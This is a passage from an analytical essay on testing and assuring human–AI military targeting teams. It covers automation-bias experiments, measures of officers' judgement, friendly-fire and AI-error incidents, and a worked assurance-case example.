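The tool is right 90 times and the officers 80 times in each column, so separate tests would give identical results for the two teams, even though one approves more than three times as many wrong targets as the other. The officers' 20 mistakes could include none, some or all of the tool's 10 errors, so the separate scores are consistent with anything from zero to ten wrong approvals. To narrow that range, testers need to know what share of the tool's wrong recommendations the officers accept.

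Better software doesn't necessarily make a better team, either. Helmer and colleagues compare a tool that is 95 per cent reliable, but whose errors people struggle to correct, with one that is 90 per cent reliable and that people work with well. Suppose officers catch one in five of the first tool's errors and four in five of the second's. They would let through four wrong recommendations in every 100 from the first tool and two from the second. Helmer and colleagues also note that testers often overlook correct recommendations that people reject. There are 18 or 13 of these in the table.

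Beaumaster and Schrater (2026), in *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, measured this kind of overlap among AI models. Copies of a model watched teammates in simple cooperative tasks and inferred hidden facts about them, such as which job each preferred. Copies of GPT-5.4-mini misread 32 per cent of the teammates they had evidence about, and copies of the stronger Claude Opus 5.5 misread 11 per cent. The chance that all three observers misread the same teammate fell much less, from 16 to 9 per cent. If their errors had been independent, it would have fallen from 3.4 to 0.15 per cent. Human judgements showed a milder version of the pattern, although this analysis was exploratory.

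An officer probably resembles a targeting tool less than two copies of a model resemble each other. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on software security, points out that people and generative models learn from different data by different processes. It cites evidence that altered images that reliably fool image classifiers measurably affect people only under severe time limits, and even then much less. Haste may therefore reduce the independence that makes the officers' review worthwhile. The paper adds that a particular person's independence from a particular machine has to be measured, and that a badly organised review can easily destroy it. For example, an officer who sees the tool's score before the imagery may search for a tank rather than judge independently what the imagery shows.

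Researchers often assume independence anyway, because it simplifies the mathematics. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (2026) defends the assumption for easy cases, where people make few mistakes, mostly random ones. In targeting, the dangerous recommendations are more likely to involve hard cases.

### How the machine changes the people around it

Even a good measurement of overlap could mislead if the officers made their judgements before the tool arrived. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviews 240 testing practices for software that pursues goals through many steps. It points out that introducing such software changes who decides what, who talks to whom and who knows what.

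In one scenario, separate AI agents plan supplies, strikes and intelligence collection, and another agent combines the plans. Each plan may be sound on its own, but the plans may assume different positions for the same forces. Staff officers used to combine the plans, and talking to one another gave them a chance to notice such conflicts. The officers are as competent as before, but they no longer have those conversations. In another scenario, an officer coming on watch inherits a picture of the battlefield in which the software has mixed its inferences with observations without marking which is which. The officer may then mistake an inference for an observation and treat it as independent confirmation of what the software inferred.

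Blaming the operator can hide a failure that involves both the person and the machine. In *Why Are People's Decisions Sometimes Worse with Computer Support?*, Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009) describe someone who misses a danger because the computer raised no alarm. They warn that calling this "over-reliance" may lead to ineffective remedies. More training would do little to help if the alarm was the operator's only sign of danger.

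Separate tests are still useful. A tool with 10 errors in 100 recommendations cannot cause more than 10 wrong approvals, and a tool with one error in 10,000 might be safe enough whatever the officers do. But that tool's accuracy would not show that the officers were exercising judgement, which the American policy requires.

A more serious objection to testing whole teams is that they can be tested far fewer times than software alone. Software can run through thousands of cases overnight, whereas Helmer and colleagues expect tests of most military systems to have tens of human participants at best. They also say that nobody yet has a validated way to simulate the people. Testers therefore have to choose their scenarios carefully, which requires some idea of where the team is likely to fail.

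### Tracing failures between person and machine

Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, offer a way to find those places during design. ("Left shifting" means moving work to an earlier stage of a project.) They illustrate it with a fictional air traffic control tool that recommends where to fit an unplanned landing into the schedule. The example draws on an incident in December 2023, when an overloaded controller missed a chance to land an aircraft sooner after it had declared a fuel emergency. The method has five steps:

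1. **Draw the activity.** The analyst draws a diagram with separate lanes for the person and the machine. Each follows its own loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, possibly at a different speed. In the example, the controller and the tool each work out a landing order, and the controller chooses between them.
2. **Find the interactions.** These are the arrows that cross between lanes. The tool's recommendation, for instance, becomes something for the controller to observe.
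3. **Apply general types of failure.** The analyst examines each arrow through one or more "lenses", which are standard sets of questions about what could go wrong.
4. **Make the failures specific.** "The output is unstable" becomes "the recommended landing order keeps changing".
5. **Trace causes and effects.** The analyst follows each failure backwards and forwards through the diagram.

Larwood and colleagues describe two lenses. The human intent lens concerns whether the person means to use the output as the designer intended, and covers use, misuse, abuse and disuse. The machine behaviour lens has six parts, which the table illustrates with invented examples for the targeting tool.

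| Property | What the analyst asks | Possible failure in the targeting tool |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | How often is the output acceptable? | It is right about tanks but often wrong about lorries. |
| Bias | Do the bad outputs follow a pattern? | It scores any vehicle near a barracks too highly. |
| Variability | Does the same input always give the same output? | Two officers submit one image and get different rankings. |
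| Stability | Does a small change in input cause a large change in output? | A passing shadow turns a "reject" into a "recommend". |
| Uncertainty | Does the tool handle and report doubt properly? | It gives a blurred image and a sharp one equal weight. |
| Robustness | Does performance decline gradually near the operating limits? | It fails abruptly in the first snow. |

The air traffic example shows why it matters to trace both the effects and the causes of a problem. Suppose the controller cannot understand a recommendation in time. The tool is then no help, and if this happens repeatedly, the controller may start to ignore it (disuse) or follow it without understanding it (misuse). The analyst can trace the problem back to two possible causes. The data may come from the edge of the conditions the tool was built for, or the landing order may change with every small change in the input.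 Larwood and colleagues suggest warning the controller near that edge, training people to trust the tool to the right degree, and monitoring them for unusual patterns of acceptance. They acknowledge that the edge may be hard to detect.

Each traced failure is a possible defeater in an assurance case. Larwood and colleagues call their method non-exhaustive, offer no fixed procedure for tracing failures, and leave lenses for matters such as resilience and security to future work. They also restrict the method to failures that arise from the presence of an autonomous system, so conventional human-factors and safety engineering must cover the rest. They give no probabilities and do not compare the method with any other, so its value in practice remains unproven.

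The wrong approvals rose from two to seven because the person and the machine were looking at the same bad information, and neither lens directly checks for this. A careful analyst might notice during tracing that both "observe" steps draw on one source, but it would be safer to check the information condition for informed judgement at every interaction.

### What published guidance adds

The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a review by an expert committee in the United States, found limited research and guidance on how to analyse, design and evaluate human–AI teams. It also found that developers often did not study the setting in which people would use their systems. The committee saw promise in a simulator test that measures how people and machines work together before, during and after a disturbance. For the targeting team, testers could cut one intelligence feed halfway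 through an exercise and watch whether the officers notice and what they do about the recommendations that depended on it.

MITRE's *Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide*, by McDermott, Dominguez and colleagues, gives designers a starting point, with requirements that a project can adapt and a method for consulting users. More recent guidance from the US Department of Defense (DoD) supports both testing the team and arguing from the results. *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), a DoD guidebook for tests during development, calls testing of teaming and calibrated trust critical for avoiding costly rework. A second DoD guidebook (2025), on autonomous systems, includes assurance-case arguments among its recommended practices.

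There is less agreement on how much evidence would be enough. Richard and colleagues derive ten assurance claims from their review, but none covers whether people can supervise the system effectively. They explain that this is a property of the operator and system together, and that evidence for it requires human-subjects methods outside the practices they reviewed. Helmer and colleagues also polled their audience informally about what human-centred testing involves. Most agreed that it means testing systems with human operators in realistic conditions, but more rejected than accepted the idea that it means measuring human performance. A project could easily follow the majority view by including officers in its tests but measuring only the software's performance.

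### Distributed agency or a handler

How testers picture the team partly determines what they measure. Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, argues that people and AI share the capacity to decide and act, and that this "distributed agency" arises from how they interact. Arrangements range from those that leave more room for human choice to those that give the machine's output more influence. She criticises military planners for treating the machine as a tool whose strengths make up for human weaknesses. Giving a task to a machine also creates new weaknesses, such as difficulty staying alert while the machine does most of the work.

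Bode wants militaries to map the balance between people and machines in each function and how it changes over time. She thinks a large role for the machine may be less troubling in data processing than in nominating targets. An assurance case built on her account would have to show how far people can still change the result in each function. Evidence might include how often officers add a target that the software missed or drop one that it ranked highly. The case would also need an argument that the balance suits the task, because Bode regards the choice of balance as ethical as well as technical.

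In *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, Wood proposes that people act as "handlers" of opaque AI systems, as soldiers do with combat dogs. A handler cannot inspect a dog's reasoning, but knows from long experience when the dog is likely to misbehave. Wood wants handlers to take part in the AI's training, try to trick or break it, go with it on operations, and help investigate its mistakes afterwards. The handler is responsible for what the system does and must halt a strike that would put civilians at too much risk. On this view, the assurance case should identify the handler and show that he or she has worked with this system, can predict where it will fail, and can stop it.

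Wood acknowledges several of the comparison's limits. A fault in one AI system can spread through a network to many weapons at once, and a mistake may point to a wider defect in the software. Handlers can also grow too attached to their machines. Wood cites a bomb-disposal soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to recover a robot. Wood presents the approach as a sketch and leaves much of the practical and psychological research to others.

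Wood and Bode disagree more sharply over responsibility. Wood thinks that naming a handler makes responsibility clear. Bode warns that a person with little real influence may still take the blame, which the scholar Madeleine Clare Elish calls being a "moral crumple zone". A named handler is useful to an approver because a claim about one person's abilities is easier to test than a claim about the balance of agency. But the comparison with dogs assumes that the handler can observe the scene independently, which the assurance case would have to prove. A dog's handler can see the street without the dog's help, whereas an officer with a targeting tool may see only what the tool displays. If so, long familiarity with the tool will not help the officer discover that the depot is now a shelter. Bode's mapping would help expose this problem because it involves identifying what the officer can actually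 change.

### Where the team ends

Both accounts cover more than the person at the screen. In his article on reliability, Wood calculates that replacing one rifleman with a robot requires at least a roboticist, a computer scientist and an armaments specialist, plus any crew needed to transport it. All of them affect how reliable the robot is. A targeting team might also include the commander who sets the pace, the firm that supplies the imagery, the developer's support staff, and the people who fit the software into the headquarters' routines.

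Anyone writing an assurance case has to decide where the team's boundary lies, and the choice changes the claim. Each row below adds people to the team in the row above.

| The team extends to | What the case claims | What it still assumes |
|---|---|---|
| The operator | An officer with current imagery and enough time will reject most wrong recommendations. | Others provide the imagery and the time. |
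| The crew | Analysts will pass their doubts to the officer before the decision is due. | The commander keeps enough analysts on duty. |
| The commander | The headquarters will not accept more recommendations than its staff can check. | The imagery is current. |
| The data suppliers | The staff will receive current imagery, or a warning that it is old. | The developer does not alter the software unannounced. |
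| The developer's support staff | Nobody will change the software's settings without telling the headquarters. | The case has identified everyone who can change them. |

Using the invented figures from earlier, suppose that the imagery is out of date on one day in five. The tool makes 10 errors in every 100 recommendations whether or not the imagery is current, but the officers catch 80 per cent of those errors when it is current and 30 per cent when it is out of date. Suppose also that the approver will accept two wrong approvals per 100. A case that stops at the operator meets this limit because it assumes current imagery. Once the case includes the suppliers, the average rises to three (0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 7) and the claim fails, even though the officers and the software are the same.

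The boundary should therefore include anyone whose ordinary mistakes or routine changes could push the result past the accepted limit without the rest of the team noticing. People outside it can appear in the case as assumptions, provided that someone inside is responsible for checking that those assumptions still hold. The officers can see when a colonel doubles the workload, and can object, but they may have no way of knowing that a supplier has sent last month's photographs.

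A wider boundary makes it harder to say who answers for the result. Richard and colleagues describe a coalition in which one country connects its own system to a shared planning network. The certified list of components is immediately out of date, and so is the boundary that determined what each country was answerable for. Commercial suppliers are similarly difficult because a military approver cannot give them orders. The assurance case can rely on an imagery firm's staff only if a contract requires them to flag old pictures and allows the ministry to check that they do.

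## What evidence can show about people's judgement

Once an approver knows who belongs to the team, the case for the targeting software still rests on the claim that officers will notice when the software is wrong and act on it. Evidence for that claim can come from laboratory experiments, trials in simulators and exercises, records of use, and accident inquiries, each of which supports a different kind of conclusion. An experiment can show that changing the task changes what people do, but a headquarters cannot learn from an experiment on students how many bad recommendations its own officers will catch. An inquiry can explain one accident in detail without showing how often similar accidents nearly happened.

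### Experiments with civilians

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Britain, to decide whether aircraft belonged to their own side or an enemy. After practising on five aircraft with feedback, participants judged ten more, with 7 or 10 seconds for each and some identifying features hidden. After most answers, a "team member" offered an opinion, and participants could then change their answer. The experimenters varied whether they described this adviser as an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as extensively tested or still undergoing testing. They also varied whether its advice was right.

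Participants switched in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. Other things being equal, the predicted chance of switching after AI advice was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, rose to 25 per cent with more background, then fell to 16 per cent for people with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know.

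Switching answers is an awkward measure of automation bias, because a person who switches from a wrong answer to a right one has used the adviser well. The participants were also poor at the task, averaging 2.65 correct answers out of 5 during practice, when guessing would average 2.5. It is sensible for someone who is guessing to take advice from a well-tested machine. The experiment is good evidence that people's background and what they hear about a machine affect how readily they defer to it, but poor evidence of how often a trained officer would wrongly defer.

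In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) gave people worthless advice during a simulated drone mission. Participants saw eight images in quick succession, each marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot that had introduced itself as fallible agreed or disagreed with them at random. Participants answered again and then decided whether to fire a missile. They never learned during the task whether they had been right.

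The first experiment involved 135 people from a university, and the second involved 423 people online. When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification in 58 per cent of cases in the first experiment and 67 per cent in the second. Their accuracy in those cases fell from 72 to 54 per cent in the first and from 65 to 41 per cent in the second. They changed their minds about firing at similar rates, although they were more reluctant to reverse a judgement that the target was civilian. Making the robot more human-like had little effect. A plain machine that displayed its verdict in a text box still produced reversals in 65 per cent of cases.

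Nothing real was at stake, although the experimenters reminded participants that mistakes could kill children, and participants reported taking the task seriously. Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that the task was not especially stressful and did not resemble real military procedures for detecting threats. Participants could deliberate for as long as they liked, but the symbol was gone, so they could not find the answer by looking at the image for longer. The result therefore supports the narrow claim that when people can neither check a machine's answer nor find out later whether it was right, many of them will adopt it even if it is no better than chance. Some targeting work is like this, since a headquarters may never learn who was in a building.

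### Cadets at West Point

Military training might make people behave differently. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, ran the aircraft experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy, who will become Army officers. They compared the cadets with 702 of the earlier participants who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. The cadets volunteered from a compulsory course, and 45 per cent of those invited took part. Each earned a bonus worth 0.1 per cent of the course's points for finishing, so they lost nothing by answering wrongly.

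The main comparison covers the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice. When the AI's advice was wrong, cadets followed it an estimated 8.3 per cent of the time and civilians 18.2 per cent, after adjustment for age, sex, practice scores, attitudes to AI and background in it. The 95 per cent confidence intervals are 4.4 to 12.1 and 15.0 to 21.3, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation for the gap. (The unadjusted figures of 3.9 and 9.0 per cent are lower because they also count rounds in which the advice was right.)

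Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and teaching about AI made the cadets better at judging when to rely on a machine, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. West Point selects its students, and these cadets took the survey three years after the civilians did. They also got 77 per cent of the practice aircraft right, against 52 per cent for the civilians. Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores and background in AI, but neither predicted who would follow wrong advice, which is some evidence against the idea that knowing more about AI protected the cadets. A better test would train a randomly chosen half of a group of officers and compare them with the other half.

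The cadets also switched almost twice as often when the experimenters described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5 per cent of rounds, against 4.6 per cent). Kahn and colleagues count this as a sign of good judgement, because testing is a reason for confidence. But the "extensively tested" adviser was no more accurate, since the experimenters had randomised whether its advice was right. The cadets could not have known this, so it was reasonable for them to rely on the description. A formal approval is a similar kind of statement, and officers who hear that their software has passed its assurance may defer to it more, including when it is wrong. If so, trials held before the approval will overstate how carefully officers check the software afterwards.

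Another reported result probably overstates how often people rejected correct advice. Kahn and colleagues write that both groups did so in about 45 per cent of rounds, which would make undue distrust far more common than undue trust. For the cadets, this is 229 rounds out of 516. But 516 is about the number of easier rounds in which the cadets received any AI advice, so it seems to include rounds in which the adviser agreed with them. The advice would have been right in roughly 258 of those rounds. If the cadets had rejected it in 229, they would have turned down good advice almost nine times in ten. More likely, in most of those 229 rounds they had already given the right answer and kept it.

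People gave way in 8 per cent of cases in one experiment and 67 per cent in another, but the difference has at least as much to do with the tasks as with the people. The cadets could compare the aircraft with a guide, while Holbrook's participants had to rely on a fading memory. Holbrook and colleagues also counted only cases of disagreement, whereas some of the wrong advice that the cadets received would have matched a wrong answer they had already given. An assurance case should therefore not use either percentage as the rate at which officers accept bad recommendations.

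People may also defer more to machines about facts than about right and wrong. *Robots in the moral loop*, a 2025 field study, compared robot and human advisers on ethical decisions in military scenarios. Participants often doubted that a computer could understand morality, and some would use it for intelligence but not for advice. None of those advised by the robot described following it blindly. But these are participants' own accounts, and few people would admit to blind obedience.

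The aircraft and drone experiments used scripted or random advice rather than a working AI system. A current language model can defend a wrong answer fluently and respond to follow-up questions, which may make its errors harder to reject. The cadet experiment also could not measure how often people miss a danger when the machine raises no alarm, because participants who received no advice could not change their answers.

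### Measuring a particular team

In a simulator or exercise, the intended officers can use the intended software under a realistic workload. The results can therefore support a claim about that team under the tested conditions, which a general experiment cannot do.

| Measure | How testers take it | How a good result can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Situation awareness | They freeze the exercise without warning, blank the screens, and ask what is where, what it means and what will happen next. | The officer may know the answers but not use them in the decision. |
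| Workload | Officers rate the mental demand, time pressure and effort after each session. | The work feels easy to someone who approves everything unchecked. |
| Fit between trust and reliability | They compare how often officers rely on the software with how often it is right. | The averages can match even if officers trust it in the wrong cases. |
| Seeded-error trial | They plant known wrong outputs and count how many the officers reject. | Planted errors may be more obvious or more frequent than real ones. |

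When testers freeze an exercise to ask questions, officers also learn what the testers care about. If testers have asked an officer about civilian vehicles twice, the officer will start looking for them. Testers can reduce this effect by varying the questions and freezing only some sessions.

The average rate at which people accept software's recommendations is weak evidence that their trust matches its reliability. Suppose software is right 90 per cent of the time and an officer accepts 90 per cent of its recommendations. If she chooses which to refuse at random, she will on average accept 90 per cent of the wrong ones. Testers need to compare how often she accepts right recommendations with how often she accepts wrong ones. Questionnaires about trust are even weaker evidence. In the West Point comparison, cadets averaged 0.61 and civilians 0.59 on a trust scale from 0 to 1, but the civilians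 were about twice as likely to follow wrong advice.

Seeded-error trials most directly test the claim that officers will catch mistakes. Evaluators also have to count the correct recommendations that officers reject, because an officer who rejects 30 per cent of all recommendations at random will catch about 30 per cent of the planted errors.

An officer can correctly reject a target without having made an informed decision. Suppose the software recommends an arms depot that has become a shelter, and an officer refuses because the image is blurred. The testers would record a success, but the officer might approve the same target if the image were sharp. To check whether the relevant fact affects decisions, testers can write two versions of the case that differ only in whether they include a recent report that families have moved in, and give each version to different officers. If 80 per cent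 refuse the target with the report and 20 per cent without it, the report is influencing their decisions. If the figures are 80 and 75 per cent, most of them are refusing for some other reason. Testers can also ask officers to explain their decisions, but people sometimes construct a reason afterwards, so it is useful to compare the explanation with a log showing whether the officer opened the report before deciding.

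### The gap between trials and combat

People check a system's recommendations more when they know they are being tested. Officers in a trial of targeting software will probably guess that some recommendations are wrong and look for the errors. In service, they may check less after seeing the same software be right for weeks.

Trials can also overstate how well people catch errors, because testers plant errors more often than real software makes them, and frequent errors keep people alert. If real software makes one mistake in 100 recommendations, an officer would have to work through about 2,000 to encounter 20 mistakes. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. A team that catches most errors when one recommendation in ten is wrong may therefore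 do much worse when one in a hundred is wrong, so improving the software could make its remaining mistakes harder for people to catch.

Testers can partly correct for this by hiding a few errors in long, ordinary shifts. They can also repeat the trial with rarer and rarer errors to see whether officers catch a smaller share of them. Some airports insert fictitious weapons into X-ray images during normal work, so that screeners never know when they are being tested. A headquarters could do something similar in routine training. In live operations, it would first have to make sure that approving a fictitious target could not lead to a real strike.

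Other differences are harder to remove. An exercise cannot reproduce the fear of being attacked, months of broken sleep or the knowledge that a mistake will kill someone. These differences could push the results either way. Cadets answering a 12-minute survey for a tiny bonus may have taken less care than they would in war, but they were also safe and under no pressure from a commander who wanted the target approved. A good trial is therefore stronger evidence that officers *can* exercise informed judgement under the tested conditions than that they *will* in combat. If they fail in the easier setting of a trial, though, an approver has good reason to doubt their judgement in combat.

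### Records of use

Logs from actual operations avoid the artificiality of a trial. They can show how long officers spent on each recommendation, whether they opened the imagery, how often they refused, and how these changed over time. But they usually don't show whether the recommendations were correct. On its own, a 98 per cent approval rate could mean that the software is excellent or that officers have stopped checking. Later intelligence sometimes reveals whether a recommendation was correct, but mostly for strikes that somebody had a reason to investigate, and nobody may ever find out whether a rejected target was lawful.

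Figures for adoption and speed are even weaker evidence of judgement. According to TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials*, the Pentagon reported that more than 1.3 million personnel had used its GenAI.mil service, producing tens of millions of prompts within five months, which shows that the service is popular. Kahn and colleagues recount how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used the Maven Smart System, a targeting and intelligence platform, to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. An approver would still want to know how many wrong recommendations those 20 people rejected, and whether the larger staff would have caught more.

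Records can still undermine a claim. If a case includes the claim that officers compare every recommendation with independent imagery, but the log shows that they opened the imagery for only a third of them, the claim is false regardless of the trial results.

### Accidents and near misses

Accident investigators can often reconstruct who knew what, and when. Their findings can show one way a safeguard can fail, which is enough to disprove a claim that it always works. Investigators cannot calculate a failure rate from these findings, because they do not examine the many days when the safeguard worked.

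In 2003, US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 in separate accidents during the Iraq war, killing three airmen. Horowitz and Kahn describe simultaneous human and machine failures. The Patriot's automated tracking and its system for telling friend from foe both contributed, as did established practice, which favoured the automated settings. Because the organisation had made relying on the machine normal, it would be misleading to attribute the accidents only to operators trusting it too much.

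Crews can also make mistakes by rejecting a machine's correct output. Kahn and colleagues cite the *Vincennes*, whose combat system they say had correctly identified the Iranian airliner as civilian. A trial that counts only the bad recommendations people accept would miss this kind of failure.

A more recent friendly-fire case has an unusually detailed timeline. In December 2024 the American cruiser *Gettysburg* fired two missiles at two US Navy fighters over the Red Sea. It hit the first and missed the second, according to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets*. At about the same time, a legal officer elsewhere in the strike group noticed friendly markings on a contact that others had taken for an incoming cruise missile. Someone then called over the radio for the ship to stop shooting. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* reports that investigators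 found the battle watch captain, who oversaw the group's operations, did not order a cease-fire for almost five minutes.

These accounts do not attribute the incident to AI. The case matters because people in the wider team had correct information but did not turn it into an order. According to the Navy's report, quoted by The Washington Times (2025), the ship's captain had "low situational awareness" and his team could not help him regain it. But because investigators know in hindsight that the aircraft were friendly, any captain who fired on them will seem to have lacked awareness. The timeline is more useful to the author of an assurance case because it suggests a specific test, in which assessors give one team member the correct identification and measure how long the team takes to stop an attack.

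#### The Chinese ship

There is much less public evidence about a reported near miss with a Chinese ship. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, wrote for CNN on 18 September that an intelligence report had wrongly described the ship as carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The report circulated in the spring, during the war with Iran. According to Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, which summarises the CNN story, an analyst at Special Operations Command put information about the ship's cargo into a chatbot. The chatbot combined it with public sources and intercepted communications and misidentified the material. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report. Armed personnel were preparing to board, and aircraft were in the air, when officials examined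 the report more closely and found the mistake.

CNN attributed this account to anonymous sources, four of whom said that the military had moved towards intercepting the ship. The Pentagon and the special operations command in the Pacific did not respond to CNN's questions. Three Democratic senators have asked for inspectors general to investigate, but Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* notes that the material they released does not independently establish what happened. Their letter relies on public reports, so it does not corroborate them.

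CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial product. TechRadar adds that nobody has disclosed which checks the report went through or whether the analyst knew that the chatbot had introduced an error. Without those details, the episode cannot show whether the analyst had automation bias, lacked the means to check, or ignored a required procedure.

If the account is accurate, human review did catch the error, but very late. The error seems to have gone unnoticed for so long partly because of the second use of AI. The officers received what looked like an ordinary intelligence report, with no obvious sign that its central claim came from a chatbot. A test that showed the same officers a chatbot's answer on a screen and asked whether they trusted it would not have revealed this problem. A realistic trial would plant the error before the analyst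 writes the report and record who, if anyone, traces it to its source.

#### The school in Minab

The dispute over a US missile strike on an Iranian elementary school is partly about whether AI was involved in the mistake. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) puts the death toll at more than 150 and cites former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign who blame human error. The senators' letter mentions reports that an AI targeting platform relied on outdated geographical data. Air Force Times cites CNN's sources, who had heard preliminary findings that US Central Command created the coordinates from old intelligence that did not show the school. A central question in the inquiries was whether a person had verified the target, and there was no official answer at the time of that report.

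These accounts may be compatible, since old data could have passed through software to people who did not check it. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led the Pentagon's Project Maven, said there was no excuse for a command failing to verify its intelligence, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. He also said that targeting had withered as a career field over two decades, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to fill the jobs. If he is right, the military was losing some of the skills needed for human review well before the current software arrived.

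### Whether review can survive time pressure

Critics argue that human review will fail when it matters most. Militaries buy decision-support software largely to act faster. Commanders can use the time it saves to examine each target more carefully, but in war they are tempted to attack more targets instead. As the number of recommendations rises, officers have less time to check each one and accept more of them on trust, so although they still approve every target, their approval no longer works as a safeguard.

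The accounts of the Chinese ship give this some support. Știrile ProTV's *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune*, a Romanian summary of the CNN story, reports that some veteran intelligence officials think AI has put analysts under pressure to produce and distribute work faster. Several sources added that younger analysts were more likely to trust the tools without questioning them enough. A source quoted in Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* complained that there was no real guidance on how a human in the loop would prevent civilian casualties or friendly fire. These are opinions from unnamed people, but they describe the pressure that the critics predict.

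The average time between strikes does not show how long people had to judge each target, since many teams work in parallel and planners may have studied some targets for months. For example, Air Force Times cites a report that the United States hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran campaign, or one every 86 seconds on average. Kahn and colleagues consider early reports that Israeli officers using the Lavender system in Gaza had only seconds to decide on a strike probably incorrect. They attribute the way Israel used the system to the level of confidence that its commanders were willing to accept.

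The experimental evidence on time pressure is modest. In the nine-country study, participants were about 3.5 percentage points more likely to switch after AI advice in the harder rounds, and about 4 points more likely after human advice. Those rounds differed in both the time allowed and how much of the aircraft was visible, so the result does not isolate the effect of time. It also does not suggest that haste makes people defer to machines in particular, since the increase was similar after human advice.

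Defenders of human review reply that better design and training can make it effective again. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs encourage people to question the machine's output and verify it independently. The machine's explanations can backfire if they are too simple or too hard to follow. Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people think about a case before they see the AI's recommendation, or showing the recommendation only when they ask for it. They cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which such measures reduced overtrust. However, the task in that experiment was planning healthy meals. The cadet results are encouraging, but training may not have caused them.

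Many of these remedies also take time. The analyst who has 30 minutes to review 90 recommendations would need 90 minutes if she had to spend one minute on each before seeing the software's score. The headquarters can add two more analysts, cut the list to 30, or drop the requirement. Software could save some time by directing her to the doubtful cases, but only if it can detect when its own output is doubtful. Time alone would not be enough. Holbrook's participants had as much as they wanted and still deferred to the robot, because they had nothing to check it against.

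The defenders are therefore most convincing when officers have an independent source of information and enough time to use it. Testers can find the workload at which this stops being true by giving the same team comparable planted errors at 10, 20 and 40 recommendations an hour and recording the rate at which officers begin to miss too many of the errors. That rate can become one of the system's operating limits, but it will protect people only if the commander keeps to it when the software produces more targets than the staff can check.

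## A worked case for a target-recommendation team

An approver has to weigh many facts, including the workload at which officers stop catching bad recommendations. A complete example shows how much these facts depend on each other. The team below is invented, as are all the figures about its people, software, workload and trials, but the calculations would work the same way with real figures.

Published examples are scarce. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) ends with a call for case studies of actual AI systems. A near parallel is a human-factors case study from the European Defence Agency about a drone with an autonomous weapon capability. The stakeholders include the drone operator, human colleagues, a "non-human" team member that provides decision support, commanding officers and civilians around the target.

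The invented team consists of two reviewers and a commander in an army headquarters. Software scans drone images of a rural district and nominates parked vehicles and supply sites that it classifies as military. Each nomination goes to one reviewer, who compares it with a second source and either rejects it or passes it to the commander with a short note. The commander reads the note and decides whether to attack. Two people must therefore agree to an attack, but only one of them examines the evidence closely.

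### The claim and its limits

The top claim is:

> Within the operating limits, the two reviewers and the commander can exercise informed and appropriate judgement about every target the software nominates, before anyone attacks it.

"Informed" means that all six conditions for informed judgement hold for the same nomination, and "appropriate" adds the requirements of law, rank and care. The operating limits make up the rest of the context.

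| Limit | Illustrative value |
|---|---|
| Task | Parked military vehicles and supply sites, never people or moving vehicles |
| Place | One rural district, 40 km by 40 km |
| Conditions | Daylight, images less than 30 minutes old, and a second source that the software does not use |
| Workload | At most 30 nominations an hour, with both reviewers on duty |
| People | Reviewers who have passed a test without the software in the past three months |
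| System | Version 3.2 of the software, and attacks that any of the three can cancel until launch |

Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, call a description of this kind an operational domain model. It covers the conditions in which developers can show that a system is acceptably safe. Choosing the level of detail is the hard part. Designers of an office robot who list "walls" may overlook that its laser sensor cannot detect translucent ones, and designers of a shuttle bus need to list children separately from adults. In the targeting case, "supply site" is too coarse if families shelter in some of the buildings, but each extra distinction multiplies the combinations to analyse.

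The limits have to cover what people have the authority to do as well as physical conditions. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence*, a survey of AI in robots, ties each claim of trustworthiness to a particular configuration, task, environment and authority structure. On that view, a second headquarters that uses the same software but requires reviewers to get permission before rejecting a nomination would need its own case.

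Hawkins and colleagues split their top safety claim into two parts, that the system is sufficiently safe inside its limits and that it remains so outside them. The targeting case needs the second part because the team can cross a limit without noticing. Light fades gradually at dusk, and busy reviewers may carry on after the images have become too dark. Hawkins and colleagues recommend a margin for such boundaries, so a drone that can fly safely in winds of up to 15 km/h might treat 12 km/h as its limit. They also accept an indirect measurement where the direct one is difficult. The headquarters could therefore use the time of day instead of measuring light, and have the software stop nominating targets an hour before sunset.

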